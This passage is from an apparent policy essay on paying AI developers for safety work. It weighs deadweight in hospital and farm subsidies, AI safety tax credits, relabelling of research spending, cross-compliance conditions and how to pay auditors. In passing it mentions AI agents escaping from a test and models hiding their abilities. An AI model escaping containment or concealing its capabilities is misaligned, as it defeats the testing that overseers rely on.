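The ineligible hospitals also sped up without being paid, so the study subtracted their change from that of the eligible hospitals. This left 7.9 percentage points a year (7.8 using the table's rounded figures) as the effect of HITECH.

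These numbers allow a rough estimate of the deadweight. In 2010 about 15 per cent of eligible hospitals had electronic records. Growth of 14.2 points a year brings the share to 86 per cent by 2015, and without HITECH's 7.9 points a year it would have been about 46 per cent. So a little over half of the hospitals with records in 2015 would have had them anyway. By then the government had paid hospitals $20.9 billion, or about $4.9 million for each eligible hospital. HITECH's extra 39.5 points amount to about 1,690 hospitals, so each additional adopter cost about $12.4 million. That is about two and a half times the average payment, compared with nine and a half times in the example of the hundred firms.

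The estimate depends on a comparison group that was a poor match for the eligible hospitals. *Meaningful Use of EHRs Among Hospitals Ineligible for Incentives* (Walker, Mora and colleagues, 2016) describes the ineligible hospitals as psychiatric, long-term care and rehabilitation hospitals. The method assumes that, without HITECH, adoption at the eligible hospitals would have sped up by the same 3.2 points as at the ineligible ones. But new technology often spreads slowly at first and then quickly, and the eligible hospitals were further along, so their adoption might well have sped up more. If it would have sped up by 6 points without HITECH, the program's effect falls to 5 points a year, and each additional adopter cost about $19.6 million.

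Adler-Milstein and Jha acknowledged the problem with the comparison group, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What New Research Says About Which Federal Financial Incentives Produce Health System*. They also could not separate the effect of the payments from that of other parts of the act, such as the regional centres that advised on adopting the systems. Hospitals had known about the coming penalties since 2009, so some of the 7.9 points may be the effect of that threat, which cost taxpayers nothing.

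Many hospitals probably planned to buy the systems eventually, and the researchers suspected that the money only led them to buy sooner. If so, much of what the government bought was earlier adoption, and the benefit shrinks as the other hospitals catch up. Earlier studies of outpatient departments had found no effect. Critics also said the conditions encouraged hospitals to tick boxes, because they rewarded using the required functions without measuring whether patients did better. A state that paid for AI safety frameworks by counting completed sections could encourage the same box-ticking.

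The hospital evidence probably overstates what a compliance subsidy would achieve for frontier AI. When HITECH began, 15 per cent of hospitals had adopted electronic health records, and adoption was voluntary. The major AI developers already had safety frameworks before any law required them, and these frameworks are now mandatory.

How much a subsidy adds also depends on the kind of work it pays for. In a 2013 study, Mariano Mezzatesta, David Newburn and Richard Woodward matched farmers in south-western Ohio who received federal money for conservation with similar farmers who did not, and compared how much land each group farmed in the approved way. They estimated that about nine-tenths of the land that enrolled farmers put into filter strips, the bands of grass that catch run-off beside a stream, would not have been used that way without the money. For conservation tillage, which means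 ploughing less, the share was only about a fifth.

Many farmers plough less without being paid because it saves them fuel and labour, whereas a filter strip takes land out of production and mostly benefits people downstream. Matching cannot rule out that the enrolled farmers were keener on conservation, which would make the payments look more effective than they were. But it is hard to explain such a large difference between the two practices this way, because keen farmers should have been keen on both.

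AI safety work probably varies in the same way. A developer wants to find faults in its own model because faults drive customers away, so a subsidy for internal testing resembles one for ploughing less. Sharing near-miss logs with competitors is more like planting a filter strip, since most of the benefit goes to others. However, the law required neither practice of the farmers. If it required filter strips, most farmers would presumably plant them without payment, and a subsidy would add much less.

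### Grants for software and AI companies

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is closer to AI regulation than any of these programmes. It requires makers of hardware and software sold in the EU to design their products securely, fix flaws after sale and report serious ones to the authorities. The reporting duties have applied since September 2026, and most of the others apply from December 2027. The EU-funded SECURE project has €16.5 million to help small firms prepare. It covers up to half of each firm's costs, to a maximum of €30,000. If every recipient took the maximum, the money would fund 550 firms.

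Like a grant towards the AI Act's duties, this is a compliance subsidy, although much of the money arrives before the main duties start. Covering half of a €60,000 cost could decide whether a small company updates a product or withdraws it. Under the AI Act, however, the same grant would cover only about 16 per cent of Renda and colleagues' lowest estimate for setting up a quality management system. It is also too early to know whether recipients will comply any better than firms that got nothing. If more firms apply than the EU can fund, it could find out at little expense by choosing among the qualified applicants by lottery and comparing winners with losers in 2028.

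In China, some city and district governments pay companies for obeying a rule on AI itself. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The local governments pay a lump sum to companies that complete the registration. This probably produces hardly any extra compliance, because a company with a finished chatbot has to register anyway to launch it legally. The payment may still help a city attract AI companies that might otherwise set up elsewhere. In that case it is a location incentive paid on proof of compliance, and it has the weakness that Arizona's judges found in Peoria's payments to a university.

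### Whose risk the rule addresses

The wiretap and data retention laws differ from AI safety laws in why the duty exists. A telephone network does not create the crimes that police investigate with wiretaps, and the carrier pays because its equipment is useful to the state. AI safety duties exist because of what the product can do. Nobody would need to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon if no developer had released a model with that ability.

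France has made the distinction part of its constitutional law. In December 2000 the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French statutes, ruled that the cost of wiretapping equipment cannot fall directly on telecoms operators, because helping to protect public order has nothing to do with running a telecoms network. The government quoted the ruling in a 2014 reply to a member of parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 55900*). The French state therefore pays for designing, installing and maintaining the systems, whatever the size of the operator. This goes further than Australia's grants, which left the running costs with the companies.

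A later French case had the opposite outcome. Since 2019 the largest operators have needed the prime minister's permission to use certain 5G equipment, under a law that French commentators have nicknamed "anti-Huawei". The Conseil d'État's *5G* explains that a refusal can be expensive because equipment from different makers does not work together, so an operator that cannot use a maker's 5G equipment must also replace its older equipment from the same maker. Two operators, Bouygues Télécom and SFR, challenged the law. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2020-882 QPC* (2021) upheld it, reasoning that securing a mobile network is directly linked to the operators' own business of running one, so the cost did not by nature belong to the state.

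The United States and France were worried about much the same equipment, but the United States reimbursed its smaller carriers while France left the cost with the operators. The French reasoning seems the better guide to whose risk it was, because the danger came from what the carriers had put in their own networks. Americans can defend reimbursement on other grounds. Many of the American carriers are small and rural, while the French operators are large national companies, and the American carriers had broken no law when they bought the equipment. These arguments concern ability to pay and changing the rules after a purchase, and they do not show that the risk belonged to the state.

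Most AI safety obligations are on the 5G side of this line. A developer that reports an incident, tests a model for dangerous abilities or writes a safety framework is dealing with risks from its own product, so the polluter-pays principle suggests the developer should pay. Protecting model weights from theft is a harder case, since the thief may be a foreign intelligence service and defending against spies is normally the state's job. But the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2020-882 QPC du 5 février 2021* (2021) notes that in France, operators of vital facilities must help protect them at their own expense, even against terrorism. A developer also has strong commercial reasons to guard its weights. It would have a better claim to be paid if a government demanded protection well beyond what the model's own dangers justify, for instance to keep a lead over a rival country.

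Other possible duties would be closer to wiretaps, such as an order that AI companies store users' conversations for the police or search them for evidence of crimes unconnected with the model. The assessment required for registration in China covers ordinary safety problems, but it also covers whether a model will produce politically forbidden content, and the political part serves the government much more than it protects the public from the product. By the French reasoning, a Chinese company has a better claim to a reward for registering than a Californian company has to a grant for filing an incident report.

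The distinction is a guide to what is fair, but it does not predict how firms will behave. The newer switches under CALEA served the state's ends as much as the older ones did, and the carriers that auditors interviewed had made all of them comply. American courts applying gift clauses do not always follow the distinction either. New Mexico's court struck down payments for moving utility lines even though the state had created that cost for its own highways.

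Some duties would serve both purposes. Suppose a state required developers to keep records of what their AI agents do, and storage cost $100,000 a year for each month of records. Investigators might need three months of records to trace an accident, while the police wanted two years. The developer should pay $300,000 a year for the first three months, because its own agents cause the accidents, and the state should pay $2.1 million a year for the other 21. In a state with Arizona's gift clause, the legislature could follow CALEA and make the longer period binding only once the state had agreed to pay for it. The police would then have to persuade the legislature every year that the older records were worth $2.1 million.

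## Tax credits for safety work beyond the legal minimum

The main objection to a compliance subsidy does not apply if the money goes only to work that no law requires. Under several American proposals, a company that does more safety research or testing than the law demands could subtract part of the cost from its tax bill. This works only if tax officials can recognise the extra work and that work remains voluntary.

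### Credits for developers and buyers

Two law professors, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, make the fullest case for such credits in *Racing to Safety* (2026). They argue that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe, because the companies keep the profits while everyone shares the gravest risks. Rules that would correct this are hard to pass in the United States, where many politicians think such rules would hold back only American firms. A tax credit can make safety research profitable without making other research unprofitable.

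One proposed framework would give developers a tax credit for safety research and buyers a tax break for choosing secure AI products. The government would also recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work.

According to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed it, the 2025 draft *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future* would reward spending on safety, including staff training in secure design, alignment research (work on making a system behave as intended), testing against deliberate attacks, and research into how a model reaches its decisions. Buyers would get a credit for products that meet standards from bodies such as NIST, the American standards agency. The draft also proposed tax surcharges on preventable risks, such as releasing a system that foreseeably damages critical infrastructure. The abstract of the published article mentions recapture but not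 surcharges.

Without the surcharges, a developer that claimed $10 million in credits could have to repay it all after a serious accident, while one that never did any safety research would have nothing to repay. A surcharge would apply to both, but officials would have to measure the risk, and Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count measurement among the main difficulties with taxes on AI.

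Arbel argued in *Catalytic Regulation* (April 2026) that Washington had little appetite for mandates, but that a senator could vote for a tax credit without having to defend restrictions on American companies. His illustrative rate for buyers was a 10 per cent credit on each token, the unit of text by which AI companies usually charge. To qualify, a model would need a certificate covering such things as resistance to attack and safeguards against misuse. He expected foreign developers to want the certificate too, just as Korean appliance makers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives.

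The cost of that credit would depend on sales, not on how much the seller spent on safety. On $20 billion of American sales, it would cost the Treasury $2 billion a year. It would also change what people buy only while some leading models lacked the certificate. Once they all had it, buyers would pay 10 per cent less for what they would have bought anyway.

Arbel's political premise has weakened since April. Illinois enacted its audit law three months later, although Congress still has not passed a law on frontier developers. His opening example also fits his argument awkwardly, because he mentions no tax credit that persuaded Volvo to act as it did. The company began fitting three-point seat belts to all its cars in 1959, almost a decade before American law required belts, and let its competitors copy the design.

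The most specific proposal is *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation dated March 2025. It proposes a 25 per cent tax credit for research in eight areas, including alignment, protection against attacks, data privacy, governance and "human-AI collaboration". To claim the credit, a company would have to spend more on such research than it did the year before, publish its findings (with sensitive parts removed) and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk as its models improve. The credit would expire after ten years.

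The publication rule is the best part of the memo. No law requires a company to share its research with competitors, so the public would get something new, and even an Arizona court could count that as a benefit.

Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* illustrates the credit with a fictional company, Matrix, that has $1 billion of pre-tax income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel describes a quarter of that spending, $10 million, as income on which Matrix pays no tax. At the 21 per cent federal rate, that exemption would save Matrix $2.1 million, or about 5 per cent of the research cost, whereas a true credit would take the full $10 million off its tax bill. A bill would have to specify which one it offers, and the exemption would probably change very little.

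According to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), tech advocates pressed Republicans to put an AI tax credit in that year's budget package. The law that passed restored the immediate deduction of research costs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (February 2026) lists four federal research credits, none of them for AI safety.

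### The orphan-drug comparison

Arbel models the developers' credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Companies were neglecting rare diseases because too few patients would buy the drugs, so Congress offered a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials. Since 1984 a disease has counted as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans.

The credit has had a large effect but has also been expensive. *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) compared rare diseases with slightly more common ones and estimated that the act raised the yearly number of new trials for long-recognised rare diseases by 68 per cent. Congress cut the rate to 25 per cent in 2018, and the credit cost $14.7 billion from then until 2025, according to a briefing note from KEI (2026), a group that campaigns on drug prices. In those years regulators approved 209 new drugs whose first use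 was for a rare disease, so the credit cost about $70 million a drug. Companies would have developed some of them anyway, so the cost of each additional drug was higher.

The comparison holds in one important respect, because drug companies in 1983 were not short of money and neither are the leading AI developers. Arbel argues that the credit changed how drug companies spent additional money, and that AI safety is also neglected because of companies' priorities. OpenAI publicly promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a safety team and, by his account, gave it 1 or 2 per cent. If he is right, a credit may be useful even when a developer can afford the work, because its purpose is to change the developer's priorities.

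The comparison with orphan drugs fails for a more basic reason. Since 1962 American law has required companies to prove in trials that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it, so the orphan credit pays for legally required tests. It worked as a compliance subsidy because companies would not otherwise have developed the drugs, and so would never have had to test them. A frontier developer will build its next model whether or not anyone pays for the tests. The orphan-drug record is therefore some evidence for funding research that nobody would otherwise do, but almost none for funding the evaluation of a model that would be built anyway.

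Congress could also set an unusually clear limit on eligibility, since officials can estimate how many people have a disease. Companies still got around it by dividing common diseases into narrow subtypes with fewer than 200,000 patients, winning the credit for a subtype, and then selling the drug to the wider market. Yin estimated that about a quarter of the trials the act generated were of this kind. AI safety has no measure comparable to a patient count, and Eyal-Cohen and Arbel concede that it lacks the clear endpoints of drug regulation.

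A credit also lowers costs without adding revenue. In *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, Yin (2008) found a lasting increase in trials for the more common rare diseases, but only a limited addition to the stock of drugs for the rarest. Some safety work is like developing drugs for the rarest diseases. A company earns nothing from publishing a detailed account of how its agents escaped from a test, and a 25 per cent credit leaves it with three-quarters of the cost. The credit will have the most effect on work that already almost pays for itself, such as making a model more reliable for business customers.

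Some of the subsidised drugs were very profitable. Endpoints News' *When orphan drugs are blockbusters* reported on a study of 315 drugs. Those first approved for rare diseases had median sales of $719 million over five years, compared with $812 million for the others. The researchers wanted companies to pay back the credits on very profitable drugs.

### Telling safety work from capability work

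Research that stops a model from inventing facts makes it safer and also easier to sell. Arbel calls the difficulty of separating safety work from capability work the most serious objection to a safety credit, and notes that models' scores on many safety tests rise with their general ability. He replies that developers already have every incentive to invest in capability, so it would make no sense for them to risk their reputations on an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy.

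Even without fraud, a company could claim the credit for work it wanted to do for commercial reasons. "Human-AI collaboration", one of the eight areas in the memo, could cover a good deal of ordinary product design. If developers are already spending all they usefully can on capability, the credit might go to shareholders and the public would be no safer. Otherwise, developers could spend the savings on performance, a risk that Jensen and colleagues also identified for cheaper computing power.

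Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also reply that officials could start with broad categories of spending they can verify, and refine them as the field matures. One way to decide what qualifies is to borrow the tests for the ordinary research credit. Under those tests, work must aim at a new or improved product or process, rely on science or engineering, face real technical uncertainty and proceed by experiment. Routine testing, quality control and most work done after a product goes on sale do not count. Inventing a way to detect whether a model is hiding its abilities would pass. Running a standard set of evaluations before each release or writing a safety framework probably would not.

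These rules would usefully exclude much of the work that safety laws require. But they only separate research from routine work, so capability research qualifies as easily as safety research. Both already earn the ordinary credit, which the Congressional Research Service estimates has an average effective rate of 8.2 per cent. A safety credit would need a further test of the researcher's purpose, which tax inspectors are poorly placed to judge.

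Computing costs are even harder to divide between safety and other work. The ordinary credit covers rented computer time, and Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* reports that OpenAI wants it to cover capacity reserved in other companies' data centres as well. A developer can run a safety experiment and a training experiment on the same chips in the same week. If it assigned 15 per cent of its computing bill to safety instead of 10, an inspector would struggle to show that the figure was wrong.

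### Relabelling and new spending

A company can also claim the credit for work it had already planned by reclassifying that work as qualifying. In 1981, the first year of the American research credit, firms raised their qualifying spending by 21.3 per cent while cutting other research, according to a 1984 paper quoted in Tax Notes' *Revisiting the Research Credit for Startups*. The change probably reflects both a real shift in their research and some relabelling.

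The best measurement of how much other spending firms relabel as research comes from China, where firms got a lower tax rate once their research spending passed a set share of sales. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, estimated that 24.2 per cent of reported research spending was relabelled. Rao and Simcoe, in *Tax Incentives for Research & Development*, a review of the evidence, treat this as a likely upper limit for countries with smaller incentives and better auditing. A study of small Canadian firms found no clear sign of relabelling. Relabelling may be more common in safety research, because its boundaries are much vaguer than those of research in general.

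Ordinary research credits produce new research despite the relabelling. Rao and Simcoe conclude from earlier reviews that each dollar of lost tax revenue produces about a dollar of extra research. Estimates from individual studies range from 66 cents, across 14 countries, to more than $3 for small Dutch firms. In the 14-country study, a 10 per cent fall in the cost of research led small firms to do about 14 per cent more research and large firms 5 per cent more.

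A 25 per cent credit would lead Matrix, a large firm, to raise its spending on safety research from $40 million to about $45 million. The Treasury would give up $11.25 million in revenue to get $5 million of new research, or 44 cents of research for each dollar. If Matrix responded like a small firm, it would add $14 million and the Treasury would give up $13.5 million. A return of 44 cents can still be worthwhile if the research helps enough other people, and economists typically find that research is worth two to four times as much to society as to the firm that pays for it. But those estimates cover research in general, and nobody has made a comparable one for AI safety.

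More spending also may not produce more research. If only a few hundred people can do a certain kind of work, a credit may mostly raise their salaries. The USC Schaeffer Center's *How Does Corporate Tax Policy Influence Innovation?* found that tax incentives raise research spending but seem to have a much smaller effect on the resulting innovation.

Developers that lose money would gain less from a credit. In *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States*, Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) calculated that research tax benefits were worth 36 cents per dollar of research to the average firm, but only 23 cents to young, small firms making losses. Haykel suggests that such firms could receive the safety credit in cash or sell it. OpenAI would then get taxpayers' money while losing billions of dollars, and as a very large firm it would probably respond weakly to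 the credit.

The usual answer to relabelling is to pay only for increases in spending. Haykel argues that the memo's rule, under which a company must spend more than it did the year before, ensures that the credit rewards new work. But in his own example he applies the 25 per cent to all $40 million, so the credit also rewards spending that is not new. If Matrix had spent $39 million the previous year, it would receive $10 million for adding $1 million. If it had spent $40 million, it would receive nothing. Matrix could also earn the credit by moving spending from one year to the next. If it had been spending $50 million every year and earning no credit, it could spend $40 million one year and $60 million the next, and collect $15 million in the second year without increasing its total.

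Applying the credit only to the increase in spending would remove the cliff, but also nearly all of the incentive. An extra dollar spent this year would earn 25 cents, but it would also raise next year's baseline by a dollar and reduce next year's credit by 25 cents. Congress had a milder version of this problem with its original research credit, which used a three-year average as the baseline and left some firms worse off for doing more research. It has revised the formula several times since. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the present credit, with headline rates of 20 and 14 per cent, is no better at targeting new research than a flat credit on all research would be.

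A company choosing its own projects under a tax credit will tend to choose those with the highest private return, which least need help. Grants avoid some of this, because officials choose the project and can refuse to fund what a company has already announced. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that public grants remain essential for exploratory safety research, partly because companies have to pay for that research up front.

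### When the law catches up with the credit

Suppose Congress creates a 20 per cent credit for voluntary safety evaluations, to run for ten years from 2027. A developer is considering a $2 million yearly test of whether its newest model can break into company networks. It expects to gain $1.7 million from the test by finding faults early and reassuring customers, so without help it would lose $300,000 and would not run it. The $400,000 credit would leave it $100,000 ahead, so it runs the test. This is close to the best result a subsidy can achieve, because the public gets a $2 million evaluation for $400,000.

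A new law then makes the test compulsory from January 2028, with a penalty large enough to ensure that the developer complies. The credit still pays $400,000 a year, but it no longer affects whether the developer runs the test. The developer receives $4 million over the credit's ten-year life, but only the first $400,000 pays for testing it would not have done anyway.

The result is worse with several developers. If five run the test in 2027 and three would have done so anyway, the Treasury spends $2 million to get two extra evaluations, or $1 million each. By 2036 it has spent $20 million on the same two evaluations, or $10 million each.

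Arbel replies that rewards prepare the way for mandates. The evaluations in 2027 would show legislators what a good test looks like and roughly what it costs, and a better law in 2028 might well be worth $2 million. That is a good argument for the first year's credit, but not for the other $18 million, which the government would pay after it had learned this.

The simplest remedy is to end the credit for work on the day a law requires it. If the law requires a $2 million test and the developer runs a $3 million one, a 20% credit should apply only to the extra $1 million and cost $200,000 instead of $600,000. Where the legal duty is vague, officials will have trouble telling required work from extra work.

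Ending the credit as soon as the duty begins may discourage developers from volunteering. The developer gains $100,000 from volunteering in 2027, but loses $300,000 in every later year in which it must run the same test without the credit. If it suspects that its example will persuade legislators to require the test, it may prefer not to volunteer. Congress could promise to continue the credit for a year or two after the duty begins, but it would then knowingly be paying for compliance. One extra year would cost $2 million for the five developers, and it is unclear whether that would attract enough volunteers to justify the expense.

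The March 2025 memo has no rule for work that becomes compulsory, and its requirement to spend more each year makes this worse because legally required spending counts as an increase. If Matrix spends $40 million on qualifying research in 2027 and a new law forces it to add $2 million in 2028, the increase to $42 million qualifies it for a $10.5 million credit.

The gap mattered less when the group published the memo, since none of the three state frontier laws was yet in force. To earn the credit, a company must maintain a risk management policy that now closely resembles the framework SB 53 requires of large developers. The credit could pay for writing that framework under the memo's governance category, which covers oversight frameworks and risk management. The same proposal, written to support voluntary work, would therefore now partly subsidize compliance.

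Courts can also create duties. Arbel hopes that the practices a credit encourages will become the standard of "reasonable care", which judges use to decide whether a company was negligent. A developer might then owe the work to anyone its model could injure, even though no statute required it and no official could say when the duty began. A workable credit would probably have to cover work required by such duties and exclude only work required by a statute, a regulation or a company's own legally binding framework.

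The exclusion would also have to cover work required by state law. The duties come from the states, so a federal credit that excluded only federally required work would exclude almost nothing. Under such a credit, a large developer could from 2028 claim 20 per cent of the $1 million annual audit that Illinois requires, and taxpayers nationwide would pay $200,000 a year towards a duty imposed by one state.

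## Conditions that tie public money to compliance

A developer that claimed $200,000 a year in tax credits for its Illinois audit would be taking public money for obeying the law. A government can instead give a developer money for another purpose, such as research or a chatbot for public offices, and stop paying if the developer skips its audit. Farm officials call this cross-compliance. Only a compliance subsidy, like the tax credit, pays for something the developer already owes, though people often describe both arrangements as subsidies with conditions.

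*Industrial policy with conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2026) similarly defines a condition as something the government asks of a firm beyond the subsidized activity, such as training workers, which the firm would normally see as an extra cost. Exporting more in return for an export subsidy does not count, because the firm is only responding to the incentive. By this definition, a grant that pays for an incident report has no condition attached.

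### How a subsidy becomes a penalty

In 2015 the EU paid about €47 billion to 7.5 million farmers who had to follow rules on the environment, food safety and animal welfare, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Making cross-compliance more effective and achieving simplification remains challenging* (2016). Many of these rules were ordinary laws that also applied to farmers who received no subsidy. A farmer who spread manure too close to a river could therefore lose part of the subsidy on top of any fine.

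In the earlier model, a firm that cares only about money complies when its cost *c* is no more than *qF*, the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. If a firm that is caught also loses a public benefit worth *B*, the condition becomes:

*c ≤ q(F + B)*

In the example of the hundred firms, ten more complied when the state refunded half their compliance costs. Suppose instead that every firm already receives $5 million in public benefits, and that a firm that breaks the law would lose those benefits and pay the $5 million penalty. The same ten firms then comply. The state saves the $47.5 million it would have spent on refunds, because it was paying for the other benefits anyway.

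The threat to cancel a contract has to be credible. The developer that saves $5 million a year by ignoring its duties and expects a $2.5 million penalty will comply if it also stands to lose a $40 million state contract on which it makes $4 million, because its total loss would be $6.5 million. But if it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the state would cancel, its expected loss falls to $4.5 million and it will break the law. Officials may well hesitate, since cancelling would leave their own offices without the software.

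Cross-compliance also fits gift clauses better than a compliance subsidy does. Under the Gilmore rule, a developer's promise to obey the law has no value as consideration, but that doesn't matter if the software alone justifies the price.

The best evidence that cross-compliance works comes from American farms. Since 1985, farmers who grow crops on highly erodible land have had to protect the soil or risk losing most federal farm benefits across the whole farm. *Conservation Compliance in the Crop Insurance Era* (Claassen and Bowman, 2017) compares fields under this rule with similar land outside it. Between 1982 and 1997, erosion by rain fell by 6.6 tons an acre on the fields under the rule and by 3.9 tons on the similar land, so the rule seems to account for about 40 per cent of the reduction on the fields it covered. For erosion by wind, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

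The European evidence is weaker. The Court of Auditors concluded that the Commission could not tell whether cross-compliance was working. In 2015 inspectors found breaches on 29 per cent of the farms they checked, though they had chosen some of those farms because they looked risky. The average payment was about €6,300, so a 3 per cent cut for a breach would cost a farmer €188. Because inspectors checked only 2.31 per cent of farms, the expected loss before any inspection would be about €4, which would be unlikely to persuade a farmer to build a manure store. Total penalties for 2014 came to €67.5 million, or about 0.14 per cent of the payments subject to cross-compliance.

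Conditions on public money give firms that don't need it no incentive to comply. Claassen and Bowman estimated that about 10 per cent of the cropland in fields covered by the American rule was on farms that received no federal benefits and so had no incentive to meet it. Doering and Smith point out that any farmer can opt out if the benefits don't cover the cost of complying. The incentive also changes whenever the government changes its farm programmes for unrelated reasons. If Congress stopped tying crop insurance subsidies to soil conservation, the land whose farmers have only a weak incentive to comply would rise from 26.9 million acres to 45.2 million.

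For AI, the size of the extra penalty therefore depends on how much public money a developer receives, not on how dangerous its models are. The $40 million contract would be 0.08 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion. A developer that sold nothing to governments would face only the ordinary penalties, which are low in California.

### Purchasing, chip grants and CalCompute

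Government purchasing is the most obvious place to attach such conditions. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 30 March, gave state agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications in which companies seeking state contracts would attest to their safeguards and explain them. The order's examples of what to guard against are illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil liberties, so it does not make compliance with SB 53 a condition of selling to the state. A company that only attests to its own safeguards also gives officials little they can check.

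OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes a "procurement gate", a set of requirements that developers would have to meet before selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the plan as "a sequence with unstated prerequisites", because an agency cannot turn away developers that fail a test until someone has agreed on the test and trained people to run it.

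Mazzucato and Rodrik note that the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories, has conditions on share buybacks, energy-efficient supply chains and labour standards. Barring a company from spending the grant itself on buybacks would not prevent them. A company that receives $1 billion for a factory can spend the grant on construction and buy back shares with the $1 billion of its own money that it saved. To stop this, the government would have to limit the company's total buybacks, whatever the source of the money. Likewise, a company barred from spending a safety grant on more powerful models could spend the money it saved on them.

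CalCompute, the public computing cluster planned under SB 53, has no conditions yet. A consortium is supposed to recommend who may use it and for what in a report due by 1 January 2027. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, says the state can't form the consortium until the legislature provides money. The state's official listing, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed no report as of August 2026.

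Jensen and colleagues suggested studying contracts in which developers commit to a level of safety in return for cheaper computing power. CalCompute could, for example, give a smaller frontier developer $5 million of computing time a year on condition that it reports its incidents. SB 53 does not penalize such a developer for hiding an incident, so the threat of losing the computing time would be a real deterrent. However, the largest developers have far more computing power than the state could offer, and most applicants would probably be universities and start-ups, which have few duties under SB 53.

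### Terms for a compliance subsidy

If a legislature pays small AI companies half the cost of a mandatory $200,000 safety test, the terms of the grant will largely determine how much of that money it wastes.

The state should pay the $100,000 when an independent tester delivers the report, because money paid in advance does much less to encourage compliance. It should pay the same amount whether the model passes or fails, because paying more for a pass would give both the company and a tester hoping for repeat business a financial reason to want one. A company that can't afford to wait for payment could take a loan instead. KfW, Germany's public development bank, made low-interest loans for energy-efficient buildings and forgave part of the debt, with independent experts checking the work.

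Making the company pay a substantial share of the bill discourages unnecessary spending. Suppose the tester offers an extra report for $50,000 that is worth only $10,000 to the company. If the state covers 90 per cent, the company pays $5,000 and buys it. If the state covers half, the company would have to pay $25,000, so it refuses.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a more elaborate form of matching for shared safety research. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government adds more when more of them contribute. Under the usual formula, the project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers give $100,000 each, the project receives $2.5 million, of which the government pays $2 million. If one developer gives $500,000, the government adds nothing, because only one company seems to want the research. That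 developer could obtain the $2 million by posing as five companies, so the proposal calls for defences against fraud and collusion.

A time limit keeps a temporary subsidy from becoming permanent. The state would pay each company $300,000 over three years, compared with $1 million over ten. The law should set the end date, so that companies wanting an extension have to persuade the legislature to vote for one.

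An income limit keeps the money away from companies that can easily pay. It should count the revenue of affiliates, as SB 53 does, or a large company could apply through a small subsidiary. Mazzucato and Rodrik would call this an eligibility rule rather than a condition, because it isn't intended to change how companies behave.

The state could require the company to publish what it learned, with dangerous details removed, and hold back the last $20,000 of a $100,000 subsidy until it does. This would help under a gift clause because the public would get something beyond the compliance it was already due. But if publishing costs the company $10,000 and no law requires it, an Arizona court would probably not accept it as fair value for the $100,000.

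A clawback lets the state recover money if the recipient breaks a condition. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposal to recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers works similarly. A company that would lose its whole grant over any breach has a strong reason to hide one. European Union rules for farmers avoid this by cutting payments according to how serious the breach is, up to the full amount if it is deliberate. For AI, the state should claw back money for concealing an incident but not for the incident itself. It should also hold back part of the grant until the end, since it may recover nothing from a bankrupt company.

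Governments can later waive the clawback terms they attach to grants. CHIPS Act recipients must generally repay their grants if they significantly expand chipmaking in China within ten years. In August 2025 Intel announced that the federal government would take a stake of about 10 per cent in the company. As part of the deal, the government dropped the clawback and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion of grants it had already paid.

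Finally, the state could refuse money to companies facing enforcement actions, so that it doesn't subsidize a company's compliance with a law while suing it for breaking that law. If an accusation were enough, an attorney general could cut off a company's funding by filing a weak case. Newsom's order asks for reforms that would stop the state from contracting with companies that a court has found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Under a similar rule for grants, a developer could keep collecting money for years while its case went through the courts. The state could instead hold the money until the case ends.

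### Paying the auditor

All of these terms depend on someone being able to tell whether a company has complied. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, study how a government might pay private regulators to do this well. In their model, the government licenses the regulators, and every AI company must hire one. A regulator can invest in good tests, which detect an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, or save the money and detect nothing. Investing costs one unit more than the regulator earns from it. The government can't tell which regulators have invested, but the companies can tell before they decide how safe to be.

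The companies are racing to bring a new AI capability to market. A company that ignores safety moves faster but risks a disaster, and a regulator that catches the company slows it down. The analysis focuses on cases where society would want the companies to be safe but they would cut corners if nobody checked.

The government can pay a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company a regulator catches. Alternatively, it can pay every regulator 1.2 units and take the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. The table gives a regulator's profit, assuming that companies behave safely only if their regulator has invested.

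| Regulator's choice | Bounty for each catch | Payment withdrawn after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in good tests | −1 | 0.2 |
| Do not invest | 0 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a regulator that invests in good tests catches nobody, because the companies see the tests and comply. It loses money and stops investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners. Under the withdrawable payment, the regulator keeps its 1.2 units when the companies comply, so the government is paying for deterrence. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good testing, which is one unit here.

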